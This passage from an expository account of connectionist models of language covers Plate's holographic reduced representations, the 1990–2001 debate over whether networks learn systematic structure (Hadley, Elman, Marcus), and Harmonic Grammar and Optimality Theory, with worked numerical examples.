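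Chalmers used learning only to get a network that could do the transformation, and did not offer the experiment as a model of how people learn. People do not need to hear more than half of all possible sentences before they can form the passive. The experiment is enough to support his narrower claim about constituents, but not to explain why human thought is systematic.

### Plate's holographic reduced representations

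Plate had helped Pollack by programming the learning method for him, in exchange for "a nice lunch". His own method, which he first published in 1991, has no training stage. It binds two vectors of n numbers by circular convolution, an operation that engineers use to process signals, and the result is again a vector of n numbers:

t_j = Σ_k c_k x_(j−k)

The subscripts run from 0 to n − 1 and wrap around, so when n = 3, x_(−1) means x₂. Suppose the agent role is c = (0.9, 0.3, −0.3) and John is x = (1, 0, 1). Binding them gives

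t₀ = 0.9 × 1 + 0.3 × 1 + (−0.3) × 0 = 1.2

t₁ = 0.9 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 + (−0.3) × 1 = 0

t₂ = 0.9 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 + (−0.3) × 1 = 0.6

The code for John as agent is therefore (1.2, 0, 0.6).

The formula uses the same products as the tensor product, then adds them up in groups. The table shows the tensor product of John and the agent role, with each entry's group.

| | Role unit 0 (0.9) | Role unit 1 (0.3) | Role unit 2 (−0.3) |
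|---|---|---|---|
| Filler unit 0 (1) | 0.9, in t₀ | 0.3, in t₁ | −0.3, in t₂ |
| Filler unit 1 (0) | 0, in t₁ | 0, in t₂ | 0, in t₀ |
| Filler unit 2 (1) | 0.9, in t₂ | 0.3, in t₀ | −0.3, in t₁ |

Each group is a diagonal that runs from top right to bottom left and wraps around the edge of the table. The nine entries become three numbers. With vectors of 512 numbers, the tensor product has 262,144 entries and the convolution has only 512.

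To unbind John, we apply a closely related operation, circular correlation, to the result and the role:

y_j = Σ_k c_k t_(j+k)

This gives (0.9, −0.18, 0.9), which is close to John's pattern but not equal to it. Substituting the first formula into the second shows why. Each y_j is x_j times the sum of the squares of the role's numbers, here 0.81 + 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.99, plus the other elements of x times sums of products of different numbers in the role, here −0.09 each. So y₁ = 0.99 × 0 − 0.09 × (1 + 1) = −0.18. If we draw the role's n numbers at random with mean 0 and variance 1/n, as Plate required, the sum of squares will be near 1 and the other sums near 0.

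For some roles, the unwanted sums are exactly 0. With one such role, (⅔, ⅔, −⅓), the same procedure returns exactly (1, 0, 1). Plate called such vectors unitary. They remove the error from unbinding a single pair, but not the interference from other pairs added to the same vector.

Because of that interference, Plate's method also needs a clean-up memory, which stores the vector for every item the system might have to produce, compares the noisy result with each, and returns the closest. In the example, the noisy result (0.9, −0.18, 0.9) has a dot product of 1.8 with John's pattern and 0.72 with Mary's, (0, 1, 1), so the memory returns John.

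Three numbers are enough for one pair but not for a sentence. If the vectors are random with length about 1, the right filler has a dot product of about 1 with the result, and each other pair in the sum adds an error of typical size 1/√n. With n = 3 this error is about 0.58, large enough to often produce the wrong name. With n = 512 it is about 0.04. Plate wrote that typical values of n in such memories were in the hundreds and thousands.

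He also worked out how n has to grow. If there are m possible items, a vector can hold k pairs with a probability q of any error in decoding them, provided that roughly

n = 4.5 (k + 0.7) ln(m / 30q⁴)

With 1,024 possible items and a 1% chance of error, a vector needs about 365 numbers to store three pairs and about 1,060 to store ten. Plate accepted this inefficiency, although 60 bits are enough to identify the six items in three pairs. He explained that the vector stores enough information to tell which items are present but far too little to reconstruct them, and the clean-up memory supplies the rest.

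### Sentences inside sentences

A code for a sentence has the same length as a code for a word, so it can fill a role in another sentence. Plate represented "Mark ate the fish" as

S₁ = eat + agent_eat ⊛ Mark + object_eat ⊛ the fish

where ⊛ is circular convolution, and "Hunger caused Mark to eat the fish" as

S₂ = cause + agent_cause ⊛ hunger + object_cause ⊛ S₁

Plate scaled each sum to keep its length near 1. In a simulation with vectors of 512 numbers, he asked for the agent of S₁ and compared the result with everything in the clean-up memory. Mark scored 0.62, John 0.47 and Paul 0.41. The other people scored well because he had built each person's vector from shared vectors for "being" and "person" and a random vector for that individual. He calculated that a system like this would have at least a 99.6% chance of picking Mark over three other people, and 98.4% over a hundred.

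We can find out who ate the fish in S₂ in two ways. The faster is to unbind both roles in a row without cleaning up in between, but this gave Mark a score of only 0.27 to Paul's 0.23. The slower is to unbind the object of "cause", let the clean-up memory replace the noisy result with S₁, and then unbind the agent of S₁, which restores the wider margin. This works only if the clean-up memory already contains S₁, so a person who hears a new sentence inside another would have to store the inner one as an item before using it this way. Plate's method for long sequences, which breaks them into chunks, likewise adds every chunk to the memory.

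The codes can also be compared without unpacking them. The code for "John saw the fish" had a dot product of 0.71 with the code for "John saw Mark", but only 0.33 with the code for "The fish saw John", although the first and last sentences have exactly the same words.

Unlike the tensor product, convolution gives the same result in either order: a ⊛ b = b ⊛ a. The agent of the object therefore has the same role vector as the object of the agent. If we built a tree code from one vector for left and one for right, as Legendre and colleagues did with tensor products, the positions LR and RL would also have the same vector. Plate reduced the problem by giving each verb its own roles, so that the agent of "eat" and the agent of "cause" have different vectors. This does not help when a verb is nested inside itself, as in "John thinks that Mary thinks". For such cases he suggested shuffling the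 elements of the two vectors in different ways before binding them, which makes order matter.

### Size, exactness and learning

| Code | Size | Recovery of the parts | Origin of the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor product | Grows with the number of possible positions | Exact if the roles are independent | Designed |
| Pollack's memory | Fixed | Approximate, and unreliable for new structures | Learned from examples |
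| Holographic reduced representation | Fixed, but more bindings need longer vectors | Approximate, with a clean-up memory | Designed, with random vectors |

The fixed size of Plate's codes is less of an advantage for small structures. A tensor product with ten filler units represents any tree of depth 5 exactly with 630 units, while Plate's method would need about 365 numbers to hold just three pairs reliably. The fixed size matters more for deeper trees or longer word codes. With 512 numbers per word, the tensor product for depth 5 would need 63 × 512 = 32,256 units.

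Plate's code is a tensor product compressed by a fixed linear map, since adding along diagonals is linear. The equation ax + by = bx + ay, which prevents a linear memory from treating those four strings separately, therefore also holds for his codes.

Like the tensor product, Plate's method is systematic because one formula binds any name to any role. Its guarantee is only statistical, since an unlucky choice of random vectors can make a sentence decode wrongly, but longer vectors make such errors as unlikely as we wish. Pollack's memory has no such guarantee. Whether it can represent "Mary loves John" depends on its training, and Plate described its generalisation to new items and structures as "highly variable".

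Pollack's approach has the advantage that its codes were learned by back-propagation, and they grouped phrases by type without instruction. Fodor and McLaughlin could ask who had wired Smolensky's network, and the same question applies to Plate's. Plate saw a way to combine his approach with Pollack's. Back-propagation's error signal can pass backwards through a convolution as easily as activity passes forwards, so a network could keep the binding operation fixed and learn the vectors for the words.

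## Whether networks can learn systematic structure: the debate of 1990 to 2001

Smolensky and Plate designed their codes by hand. Pollack's network learned its own code but could represent few trees outside its training set. Children hear a finite number of sentences and learn to understand any number of new ones, so a connectionist theory of language must also explain how a network could learn structured representations from examples.

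The philosopher Donald Davidson had connected structure with learning in 1965. He called an expression a semantic primitive if the rules for sentences that lack it do not settle the meaning of sentences that contain it. The word "cat" is a primitive of English, but "the cat is on the mat" is not. Davidson argued that nobody could learn a language with infinitely many primitives. Each one takes some time to learn and lives are finite, so the learner's rules would always leave some sentences uncovered. He used this argument against several theories of meaning, including one that treated a quotation as a single word with no parts. On that theory, speakers would have infinitely many words to learn, because anything can go between quotation marks.

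A similar problem can arise even in a finite language. With 50 noun phrases and 20 verbs, Fodor and Pylyshyn's phrase book would contain 50,000 sentences. Someone who learned ten a day would need almost 14 years to learn them all, while someone who knew the rule would need to learn only the 70 expressions. Davidson's argument is about what a learner must end up knowing, and it leaves open what kind of learning could produce that knowledge.

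### Learning from frequencies

Fodor and Pylyshyn objected to how networks learn. A network typically adjusts its weights until its behaviour matches the statistical properties of its input. Fodor and Pylyshyn granted that hidden units can detect more abstract patterns than older theories of association allowed, but they held that all such learning is "frequency-sensitive". If a network learns to activate its node for A whenever its node for A&B is active, it does so because the two nodes have often been active together, or because a feedback signal has often followed when they were. The same procedure would connect A&B to an unrelated node C if those two had occurred together as often. A classical machine, by contrast, infers A from A&B because "A" is part of "A&B".

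A learner that is sensitive to frequency can still discover structure, depending on what it counts. One that counts whole sentences would learn only a list of sentences, but one that counts which kinds of phrase follow which kinds of word could discover that objects follow verbs and apply this to new sentences. Fodor and Pylyshyn did not prove that back-propagation always leads to the first kind of learning, so the question was open to experiment.

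### Why a learned code still needs a theory

Smolensky objected that learning rules were too weak and that learned codes would still need explaining. He had two further reasons not to leave the representation of sentences to learning. First, linguists already had detailed accounts of sentence structure, and he thought language was too hard a problem to start from scratch. Second, the traditional theory of computation rests on formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by rules. To understand what networks can compute, researchers need to know how those rules relate to patterns of activity.

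Smolensky did expect learning to supply part of the code. Once a modeller has chosen the roles, a network can learn the role vectors for a particular task by back-propagation through the units that multiply. He also proposed a rule that does not depend on the task. It is based on his definition of the best role vectors as those that minimize the total error that their overlap causes in approximate unbinding.

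If there are enough role units, the role vectors can all be at right angles, which removes the error entirely. Otherwise some overlap is unavoidable, and the total error depends on how the overlap is distributed. Suppose we need three role vectors of length 1 (agent, verb and patient) on only two units, and we measure the error by adding up the squared dot products of the three pairs. If agent and verb are at right angles, their dot product is 0 and the squares for the patient's two pairs add up to 1 wherever its vector points, so the total is 1. If the three vectors are 120 degrees apart, each pair has a dot product of −0.5, and the total is 3 × 0.25 = 0.75.

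Smolensky showed that a simple linear network can find such vectors by sending activity round a loop. The weight from unit *i* to unit *j* changes in proportion to

(activity of *i*) × (rate of change of the activity of *j*)

The weights into a unit change only when activity comes back to that unit altered, and over time these changes reduce the total error. The rule learns a pattern for each role, but the modeller supplies the list of roles, such as agent and patient, and builds in binding by multiplication.

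### Hadley's grades of systematicity

Another common complaint was that networks generalised to fewer items than they had trained on. Brousse and Smolensky answered this in *Virtual Memories and Massive Generalization in Connectionist Combinatorial Learning* with an ordinary network that learned strings of letters. After training on 50 six-letter strings, the network handled about 10,000 new ones correctly.

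How much such a result proves depends on how the new items differ from the old ones. Robert Hadley, the computer scientist who later defended Smolensky against Fodor and McLaughlin, used this difference to define three grades of systematicity in *Compositionality and Systematicity in Connectionist Language Learning* (1992). He developed the idea in a 1994 article in *Mind & Language*.

| Grade | What is new in the test sentences | Example |
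|---|---|---|
| Weak | Only the combination of words, since every word has occurred in every position it can take | "Mary saw Tom" |
| Quasi | The sentence contains another sentence, but each word in the inner one has occurred in the same position in a simple sentence | "Bob knows that Mary saw Tom", after "Jane saw Tom" |
| Strong | A word appears in a position it never occupied in training | "Tom saw Jane", if "Tom" has always been an object |

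Smolensky's four-string result is an example of the weak grade. A linear memory that has learned to reverse *ax*, *bx* and *ay* also reverses *by*, but its training strings already included *b* in the first position and *y* in the second.

Hadley argued that people reach strong systematicity early. For example, a child at the zoo asks what an otter is, and her mother points and says "this is an otter". The child may soon say "this otter is chasing the other one", though she has never heard the word as a subject. Hadley also cited evidence that very young children can understand a new name in a sentence within minutes of learning it.

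Hadley then examined two networks that seemed to answer Fodor and Pylyshyn. Mark St. John and James McClelland had trained a network to turn sentences into descriptions of who did what to whom. Ten nouns and ten verbs, in active and passive forms, gave 2,000 sentences. They trained the network on 1,750, and it interpreted 97% of the other 250 correctly. But each noun appears in each position in 200 of the 2,000 sentences. The training set would lack a noun in some position only if all 200 of those sentences were among the 250 test sentences, which is extremely unlikely if St. John and McClelland chose the test sentences at random. Hadley concluded that the network had shown only weak systematicity.

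The other network was Jeffrey Elman's simple recurrent network, which receives a sentence one word at a time and predicts the next word. After each word, it copies the activity of its hidden units to "context" units, which feed back into the hidden units along with the next word, so its predictions can depend on earlier words. Elman's first training phase used 10,000 simple sentences made from 10 nouns and 12 verbs. Hadley calculated that this vocabulary allows at most 1,320 different simple sentences, so the network had almost certainly been trained on every word in every position.

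Hadley's grades made claims about generalisation much easier to compare. But they measure how far a learner goes beyond its training, whereas Fodor and Pylyshyn's systematicity concerns which thoughts it can eventually have. A learner that needs to hear each name in both positions could still be systematic in their sense. Hadley anticipated this kind of objection. Connectionists had offered success on new sentences as evidence against Fodor and Pylyshyn, so he thought it fair to ask how new the sentences were.

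The comparison with children is also less direct than it looks, because the child at the zoo can see that an otter is an animal and knows that animals chase things, while Elman's network received only the words. Other researchers questioned whether the evidence about people settled the matter, because nobody can control what a person knows before an experiment begins.

### Networks that used words in new positions

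Several researchers tried to meet Hadley's strong standard. Morten Christiansen and Nick Chater replied to him in *Mind & Language* in 1994 with simulations in which a recurrent network could use some words in a position where they had not appeared during training, though it did not succeed in every construction. Christiansen made this work part of a larger argument in *Infinite Languages, Finite Minds* (1994). He rejected the distinction between what people know of a language and what they do with it, and concluded that recurrent networks probably have enough computing power and generalise well enough to model how people learn and process sentences.

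The reply by Lars Niklasson and Tim van Gelder, *On being systematically connectionist*, appeared alongside it. They thought it was generally unclear whether earlier models had met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. Like Chalmers, they used one network to encode structures and a second to transform the codes, and they claimed that the second network could handle items absent from its training.

Hadley also developed a network with Hayward, described in *Strong Semantic Systematicity from Unsupervised Connectionist Learning* (1995), that learned without being given the correct outputs. In training, two-thirds of the nouns appeared only as subjects or only as objects, and the network later interpreted sentences with those nouns in the other position. Its representations of sentences physically contained the representations of their parts, so a classicist could call it an implementation of a symbol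 system.

Steven Phillips, who later worked on the category theory proposal with Wilson, combined tensor products with recurrent networks in *Strong Systematicity within Connectionism*. He noted that tensors could represent structured objects but had no effective learning mechanism, while recurrent networks could learn but had not clearly shown strong systematicity. He called the combination a tensor-recurrent network.

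*Generalization, simple recurrent networks, and the emergence of structure*, a 1998 conference paper by Elman, gave the clearest result for an ordinary recurrent network. Elman argued that children hear millions of words but surely don't hear every word in every position. He made an artificial language with 1,030 possible sentences, some so rare that only a sample of about half a million would be likely to include them all. He found a training set of 1,000 sentences in which "boy" was never an object. After 1,000 and 5,000 training trials, the network's predictions roughly followed the raw statistics. After 10,000, it predicted "boy" as a possible continuation of "the girl talks to".

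Elman explained this by the contexts in which words appeared. In the artificial language, "boy" and other words for people appeared with verbs such as "eat" and "give", but never as the subject of "terrify" or "chase", which required animal subjects. The network came to represent "boy" much as it represented "girl" and "Sue", which did occur as objects. Fodor and Pylyshyn had given little reason to expect a frequency-sensitive process that treats a word as a member of a class.

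Such generalisation has limits. Elman reported that if a common word never appears in one position, the network is less likely to generalise it to that position. He thought this was useful, because some words really cannot be used in certain positions. For example, English speakers say "she melted the ice" but not "she disappeared the ice".

### Copying a digit that was always zero

The psychologist Gary Marcus argued that networks like Elman's cannot achieve another kind of generalisation, however much they are trained. In *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism* (1998), he directed this argument against models that aim to do without operations on variables, such as "copy x" or "add *-ed* to the verb stem". He had no objection to networks that implement such operations.

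His simplest example is the identity function, which returns whatever it receives. Suppose a learner sees these cases:

1010 → 1010, 0100 → 0100, 1110 → 1110, 0000 → 0000

Marcus informally asked people what output should go with the input 1111, given examples in which the output matched the input and every input ended in 0. They said 1111. Read as binary numbers, the examples are all even and 1111 is odd. Marcus trained a network with ten input, ten hidden and ten output units to reproduce even ten-digit binary numbers, then tested it on odd ones. Given ten 1s, it produced nine 1s followed by a 0. The same network learned the task easily when he trained it on all 1,024 numbers. When he trained it only on even numbers, changing the learning rate, the number of hidden units or layers, or the order of the examples did not help.

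We can see why from the rule that back-propagation uses to change a weight. For a connection from unit *a* to output unit *j*,

change in weight = η × δ_j × (activity of *a*)

δ_j = (t_j − o_j) × o_j × (1 − o_j)

where η is the learning rate, t_j is the target for unit *j* and o_j is its actual output.

Suppose a network has four input units connected directly to four output units. For simplicity, every weight starts at 0, so every output starts at 0.5, and the learning rate η is 1. We present 1110, whose target is also 1110. For the fourth output unit, δ = (0 − 0.5) × 0.5 × 0.5 = −0.125, so the weights from the first three input units fall to −0.125. The weight from the fourth input unit changes by −0.125 × 0 = 0.

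The fourth input unit is off in every training case, so its outgoing weights never change. The target of the fourth output unit is always 0, so every case with active inputs lowers the unit's weights from those inputs. When the network is given 1111, the first three inputs strongly inhibit the fourth output unit and the fourth input contributes nothing, so the unit stays off and the network outputs 1110.

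Marcus called these two properties input independence and output independence. The formula for δ_j contains only unit *j*'s own target and output, so what the first three output units learn about copying does not transfer to the fourth. Adding a hidden layer lets the output units influence one another somewhat, because they share that layer, but each output unit still has to learn its own weights from it.

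The network can represent the copying function but fails to learn it. If a designer set a strong positive weight between each input unit and the matching output unit, and made each output unit tend to stay off otherwise, the network would copy odd numbers perfectly. Marcus also stressed that the network's answer is mathematically reasonable, since the last digit was 0 in every training example.

He claims that people, by contrast, infer that SOC becomes COS when told that WXH becomes HXW and HKX becomes XKH. Marcus (2003), in *Relations between Variables*, a chapter of his book *The Algebraic Mind* (first published in 2001), adds an experiment on seven-month-old infants. The infants listened for two minutes to "sentences" with one pattern, such as *ga na ga* and *li ti li*. They then looked longer when they heard new syllables in a different pattern, such as *wo fe fe*, than when they heard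 them in the same pattern, such as *wo fe wo*. They could also tell an AAB pattern from an ABB pattern, though both contain an immediate repetition.

He did not claim that people always generalise this way. In a pointing experiment, people who received altered feedback at one or two locations adjusted mostly near those locations, much as a network with independently trained weights might.

The same limit affects models of language. Marcus trained a recurrent network on sentences such as "a rose is a rose" and "a tulip is a tulip" and then gave it "a blicket is a". People continue with "blicket", but the network did not, because it had never been trained to output that word in such a sentence. Training it first on "the bee sniffs the blicket" did not help. Marcus argued that a network trained on this pattern with 999 words would still fail on the thousandth.

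Elman's result with "boy" does not contradict this. His network had to predict any word from a class it had already learned, whereas copying requires a different output for each input. Marcus also tested how further training affects class-based predictions. A network that had learned "Mary" and "Susan" from similar sentences at first predicted both equally after "John blickets". When he trained it on "John blickets Susan" alone, its prediction of "Mary" declined. A person who heard that sentence repeatedly would be unlikely to conclude that John cannot blicket Mary.

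### Replies that change the input code

Most replies to Marcus depend on how the modeller presents the input. Elman's main reply was that the test required a network to respond to a kind of input it had never perceived. He compared it to an experiment in which kittens raised without horizontal stripes did not develop neurons sensitive to them. He pointed out that infants have far richer perceptual experience than networks, so stimuli new to them in an experiment can still consist of features they already know.

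This comparison fits a model in which each word has its own unit, so that "blicket" adds a new dimension to the input. It fits less well when the network has already used the unit in another task. Marcus trained a network to invert all 16 four-digit binary numbers, turning each 1 into a 0 and each 0 into a 1, and then to copy only the even ones, which end in 0. The network had already used the last unit for inversion, but it still failed to copy 1111.

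A distributed code might avoid the difficulty, since a new word could then be a new combination of old features. Elman pointed out that such codes are more realistic and said that they gave similar results in his own simulations. Marcus objected that some new items do contain new features. For example, a model of balance beams with a unit for each number of weights cannot generalize to one weight more than it was trained on. He also objected that distributed outputs bring back the binding problem. Suppose units 1 and 2 represent Arthur, 3 and 4 Victoria, 1 and 3 Penny, and 2 and 4 Mike. The answers "Arthur and Victoria" and "Penny and Mike" would then both turn on all four units.

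The first objection is strong for numbers but weaker for words, because a language has a limited set of sounds. If each phonetic feature has been both present and absent in the relevant positions during training, "blicket" lies inside what Marcus called the training space, where his proof does not apply. He left open how well networks generalise within that space, noting that it depends on details such as the number of hidden units. The second objection affects models that must give several answers at once, but copying a single word requires only one.

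Changing the code can also make the problem disappear. Instead of using one unit for each digit, we can represent the whole number by the activity of a single unit and connect it to a single output unit whose activity is the weight times the input. Training on 2 → 2 and 4 → 4 sets the weight to 1, the only value that fits the data, so the network returns 7 for 7. Because it can only multiply its input by a weight, the network could never learn an arbitrary list, such as the telephone numbers of people in alphabetical order. Marcus regarded the unit as a variable, its activity as the variable's current value, and the connection as an instruction to copy, so he counted the model as an implementation of a symbolic operation.

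Another suggestion was to use a moving window, as in NETtalk, to pass the digits one at a time through the same input unit, weight and output unit. This works for odd numbers too, because the network has only one weight to learn. Marcus answered that the device moving the window does most of the computation and that the whole system carries out a symbolic program: copy each digit until none remain. He made a similar argument about Niklasson and van Gelder's pair of networks. The first network encodes every possible item in a fixed bank of units and the second operates on the codes, just as a symbolic system separates encoding from computation.

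Marcus's answers raise Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma again. A network that trains each weight separately does not extend a rule to untrained units, and if a modeller redesigns it to do so, Marcus is inclined to call the result an implementation. He was more cautious about changes to the learning rule, which need not involve the input code. Goldrick, Hale, Mathis and Smolensky were working on rules that did not train each weight from local information alone. Marcus thought it too early to judge these rules, and said it would remain to be decided whether they offered an alternative to operations on variables or a way to implement those operations.

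Marcus accepted that tensor products can bind a variable to a value, but he noted that a network needs further machinery to apply an operation to what it has bound. In Smolensky's unbinding network, that machinery is the set of junctions that multiply each binding unit's activity by a number on a role unit. Every filler unit uses the same role units, so the network needs to learn only two numbers, u₁ and u₂, to read out the patient in our example with three filler units and two role units. For the first filler unit, "John loves Mary" has the row (1, 0) and the right answer is 0. "Mary loves John" has the row (0.6, 0.8) and the right answer is 1. This gives

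u₁ = 0

0.6u₁ + 0.8u₂ = 1

so u₂ = 1.25, and (0, 1.25) is the correct unbinding vector for any filler. If we gave each filler unit its own pair of weights instead, a unit that was off in both sentences would learn nothing, and a new name that used it would come out wrong.

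## From tensor products to theories of grammar, 1990 to 2006

A network that only re-creates a symbol system leaves the classicist's theory of the mind unchanged. In *Harmonic Grammar*, Legendre, Miyata and Smolensky (1990) wanted networks whose higher-level description was close enough to symbolic theory to explain its successes, but different enough to improve on them. They tried this in grammar, starting from the fact that many networks settle into the state that best satisfies their connections.

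### Harmony

We can treat each connection in a network as a preference. A positive weight favours states in which the two units have similar activities, and a negative weight favours states in which they have opposite ones. Harmony is a number that measures how well a whole pattern of activity *a* satisfies these preferences:

H(a) = Σ_ij a_i w_ij a_j

In *Optimality* (1997), Prince and Smolensky gave the example of two units joined by a weight of −2. If both units have activity +1, the harmony is 1 × (−2) × 1 = −2. If one has activity +1 and the other −1, the harmony is +2.

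In many kinds of network, every update of a unit increases the harmony. If we hold the input units fixed, the other units therefore move towards the pattern with the highest harmony for that input. A network can get stuck in a pattern that has higher harmony than similar patterns but not the highest overall, but Legendre and colleagues assumed, as an idealisation, that this does not happen.

Now suppose the pattern is a tensor product representation with two bindings, s = c₁ + c₂. If we write W for the table of weights and cᵀWd for the sum of c_i w_ij d_j over all pairs of units, then

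H(s) = (c₁ + c₂)ᵀW(c₁ + c₂) = c₁ᵀWc₁ + c₂ᵀWc₂ + (c₁ᵀWc₂ + c₂ᵀWc₁)

The first term depends only on the first binding, the second only on the second binding, and the bracket on the two together. If we call these numbers H₁, H₂ and H₁₂, the same step for any number of bindings gives

H(s) = Σ_i H_i + Σ_{i<j} H_ij

No term involves three bindings, because harmony multiplies only two activities at a time.

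Each of these numbers sums up the effect of all the weights on particular symbols in particular roles. We can therefore calculate the harmony of a sentence from a list of its constituents, without knowing the activity of any unit. The formula also limits what a grammar can do. With ten fillers and four roles, 640 numbers (40 for single bindings and 600 for pairs) determine the harmony of 10,000 possible structures. With eight roles, 2,880 numbers determine the harmony of 100 million.

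### Harmonic Grammar

Legendre and colleagues proposed that harmony measures how well formed a sentence is. A traditional rule of grammar states a condition that no well-formed sentence may violate. In Harmonic Grammar, violating such a condition lowers the sentence's harmony by a fixed amount, and the grammatical form is the one with the highest total harmony.

The German word *Bad* ("bath") ends in a *t* sound, although its stored form ends in *d*. *Review of Smolensky and Legendre, The Harmonic Mind* (Pater 2009) analyses a simplified case of this kind with two constraints. One has weight 2 and penalises a voiced consonant such as *d* at the end of a syllable. The other has weight 1 and penalises each change in voicing from the stored form. Linguists call a table of the possible pronunciations and their constraint violations a tableau.

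| Pronunciation of stored "bad" | Voiced consonant at end (weight 2) | Changed voicing (weight 1) | Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|
| bad | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| **bat** | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| pat | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| pad | 1 | 1 | −3 |

The winner, "bat", violates a constraint, but every alternative does worse. If we swap the weights, "bad" wins with a score of −1, as it does in English.

In a companion paper, Legendre and colleagues applied the method to French verbs. French speakers accept "La glace est facile à faire fondre" ("Ice is easy to make melt") but reject the same construction with students and "travailler" ("work"). Syntacticians explain this by analyzing the ice as underlyingly an object and the students as underlyingly a subject. But many French verbs pass some tests for underlying objects and fail others, and the syntactic account covers only about half the verbs. The verbs' behavior also tends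 to vary with features of meaning, such as whether the event has a natural end, but it follows no simple rule.

The researchers expressed both kinds of influence as weighted preferences and used back-propagation to fit the weights to judgements of 760 sentence types. In classifying sentences as acceptable or unacceptable, the best network made two errors and the worst made nine.

This was a better fit than any other formal account the researchers knew of, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. They counted errors on the same sentences they had used for training. Of the network's 175 weights, 143 were preferences of individual verbs, leaving only 32 for the general grammar. In a typical case, eight positive contributions totalling 32.5 outweighed seven negative ones totalling −31.0, so a slight change in any of them could reverse the result.

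Legendre and colleagues also never specified the network of distributed patterns from which they derived the grammar. They noted that a network with many more variables than the grammar can probably produce any harmony values, given the right patterns and weights. Tensor products therefore determined the form of the grammar, a sum over constituents and pairs of constituents, but not the strength of any preference.

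Checking only pairs of symbols can miss illegal trees. Suppose a grammar lets A branch into B and C or into D and E, and lets F branch into B and E. A tree with A above B and E is then illegal, yet every pair in it occurs in some legal tree. Smolensky's *Harmonic Grammars for Formal Languages* solved this by giving each rule its own version of the symbol, such as A₁ for the rule that yields B and C. E can never occur under A₁, so checking pairs is enough.

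He then scored trees so that each symbol loses one point for every link it should have, and each legal link adds two points, one for the symbol at each end. If the top symbol needs no parent, a legal tree scores 0 and any other tree scores less. The method extends to every language a Turing machine can generate. Harmonic Grammar is therefore powerful enough for human languages, but for the same reason it does little to explain why human languages are so alike.

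### Optimality Theory

Prince and Smolensky (1993), in *Optimality Theory*, replaced the weights with a strict ranking. To compare two candidate forms, we find the highest-ranked constraint on which they differ and choose the form that violates it less. No number of lower-ranked constraints can reverse that choice. Prince and Smolensky also proposed that all languages have the same constraints and differ only in how they rank them.

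Their 1997 article illustrates this with an invented word, *batak*. One constraint penalises syllables that end in a consonant, and another penalises dropping a sound. Speakers say "ba.ta" if the first constraint ranks higher and "ba.tak" if the second does, assuming that a higher constraint rules out adding a vowel at the end. The same idea works for syntax. English speakers say "it rains" because the constraint that sentences have subjects outranks the constraint against meaningless words. Italian has the opposite ranking, so its speakers say "piove", without a subject.

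Optimality Theory also gives a new explanation of why children understand words much more complex than those they can say. A child may say "ta" for "bat" yet understand "bat" when an adult says it. If a grammar is a set of rules for producing forms, the child seems to need one grammar for speaking and another for listening.

Prince and Smolensky explained both what the child says and what the child understands with a single ranking, in which constraints favouring simple sounds outrank constraints favouring faithfulness to the stored word. When the child speaks, the stored word is fixed and the pronunciations compete, so the simple "ta" wins. When the child listens, the pronunciation "bat" is fixed and the stored words compete. All the candidates share that pronunciation, so only faithfulness can distinguish them, and the child understands "bat" correctly. This explanation depends on treating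 grammar as optimisation, the idea that Prince and Smolensky took from networks.

### Learning a ranking from examples

If languages differ only in how they rank constraints, a child only has to learn the ranking. N constraints have N! possible rankings, about 3.6 million for ten, so trying them all is impractical. In *Language Learning*, Tesar and Smolensky (2000) described a much faster procedure called constraint demotion.

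The learner compares a correct form with a competitor and cancels the violations they share. Some constraint that the competitor still violates must outrank every constraint that the correct form still violates. The learner therefore moves the constraints that the correct form still violates to just below the highest-ranked constraint that the competitor still violates, unless they are already lower.

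In an invented language, the stored word *apak* is pronounced "tapa", with a consonant added at the start and one dropped at the end. There are five constraints, against syllables that begin with a vowel, syllables that end in a consonant, dropped sounds, added vowels and added consonants. At first, all five are ranked equally.

| Correct form | Competitor | Competitor's remaining violations | Correct form's remaining violations | Change |
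|---|---|---|---|---|
| tapa | pa | Dropped sound | Added consonant | "Added consonant" moves to level 2 |
| tapa | apak | Initial vowel, final consonant | Dropped sound, added consonant | "Dropped sound" moves to level 2 |
| ta (from *ak*) | silence | Dropped sound | Added consonant | "Added consonant" moves to level 3 |

The other three constraints stay on level 1, and the learner now has the right grammar.

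Tesar and Smolensky proved that N(N − 1)/2 informative comparisons are always enough if all the constraints start on one level. The key step is that a constraint in place *k* of the true ranking never falls below level *k*. Suppose the correct form violates this constraint. The competitor must violate some constraint with a higher true place *j*, and that one hasn't fallen below level *j*. The learner therefore moves the first constraint no lower than level j + 1, which is at most *k*. Each informative comparison lowers at least one constraint by at least one level, so the total number of comparisons is at most

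0 + 1 + 2 + … + (N − 1) = N(N − 1)/2

That is 45 for ten constraints and 190 for twenty. From an arbitrary starting order, the bound is N(N − 1).

Riggle's analysis in *The Complexity of Ranking Hypotheses in Optimality Theory* (2008) implies that, for N constraints, no method that learns from its mistakes can guarantee fewer than N − 1 of them. With ten constraints, the best possible guarantee therefore lies between 9 and 45 mistakes, so it may be possible to improve on 45.

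The proof assumes that the learner already has the universal constraints and receives the full structure of each example, including the stored form and the division into syllables, whereas children hear only sounds. Tesar and Smolensky suggested that a learner could use its current ranking to guess the hidden structure, use the guess to improve the ranking, and repeat. They tested this procedure in computer simulations of word stress, but the bound does not cover it.

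Constraint demotion reorders a list of ranked constraints rather than training a network, and the proof depends on strict ranking. It therefore supports Optimality Theory as a theory of grammar but does not show that a network could learn such a grammar.

### One system described at two levels

*The Harmonic Mind* (2006) combined these theories with tensor products in what Smolensky and Legendre called an integrated connectionist/symbolic architecture. They held that mind and brain are one system with two accurate descriptions, one numerical and one symbolic.

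| | Numerical description | Symbolic description |
|---|---|---|
| Representation | Vector of activities | Fillers in roles |
| Knowledge | Connection weights | Constraints and their strengths |
| Processing | Activity spreads and raises harmony | The best structure for the input emerges |
| Harmony | Sum over pairs of units | Sum over constituents and pairs of constituents |

Prince and Smolensky had compared networks and grammar to statistical mechanics and thermodynamics. Thermodynamics describes temperature without referring to molecules, but the behaviour of molecules explains why its laws hold. Similarly, a grammar need not refer to network units, but the behaviour of networks should explain why grammar works by optimisation. On this view, networks do more than implement a symbolic theory that someone could have found without them.

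Smolensky did not see himself as an opponent of symbols. *Classicism, Connectionistm, and The Harmonic Mind*, a Philosophy of Brains blog post about a conference session on the book, reports that he was surprised Fodor and his allies had picked him as "the enemy".

### Does strict ranking follow from networks?

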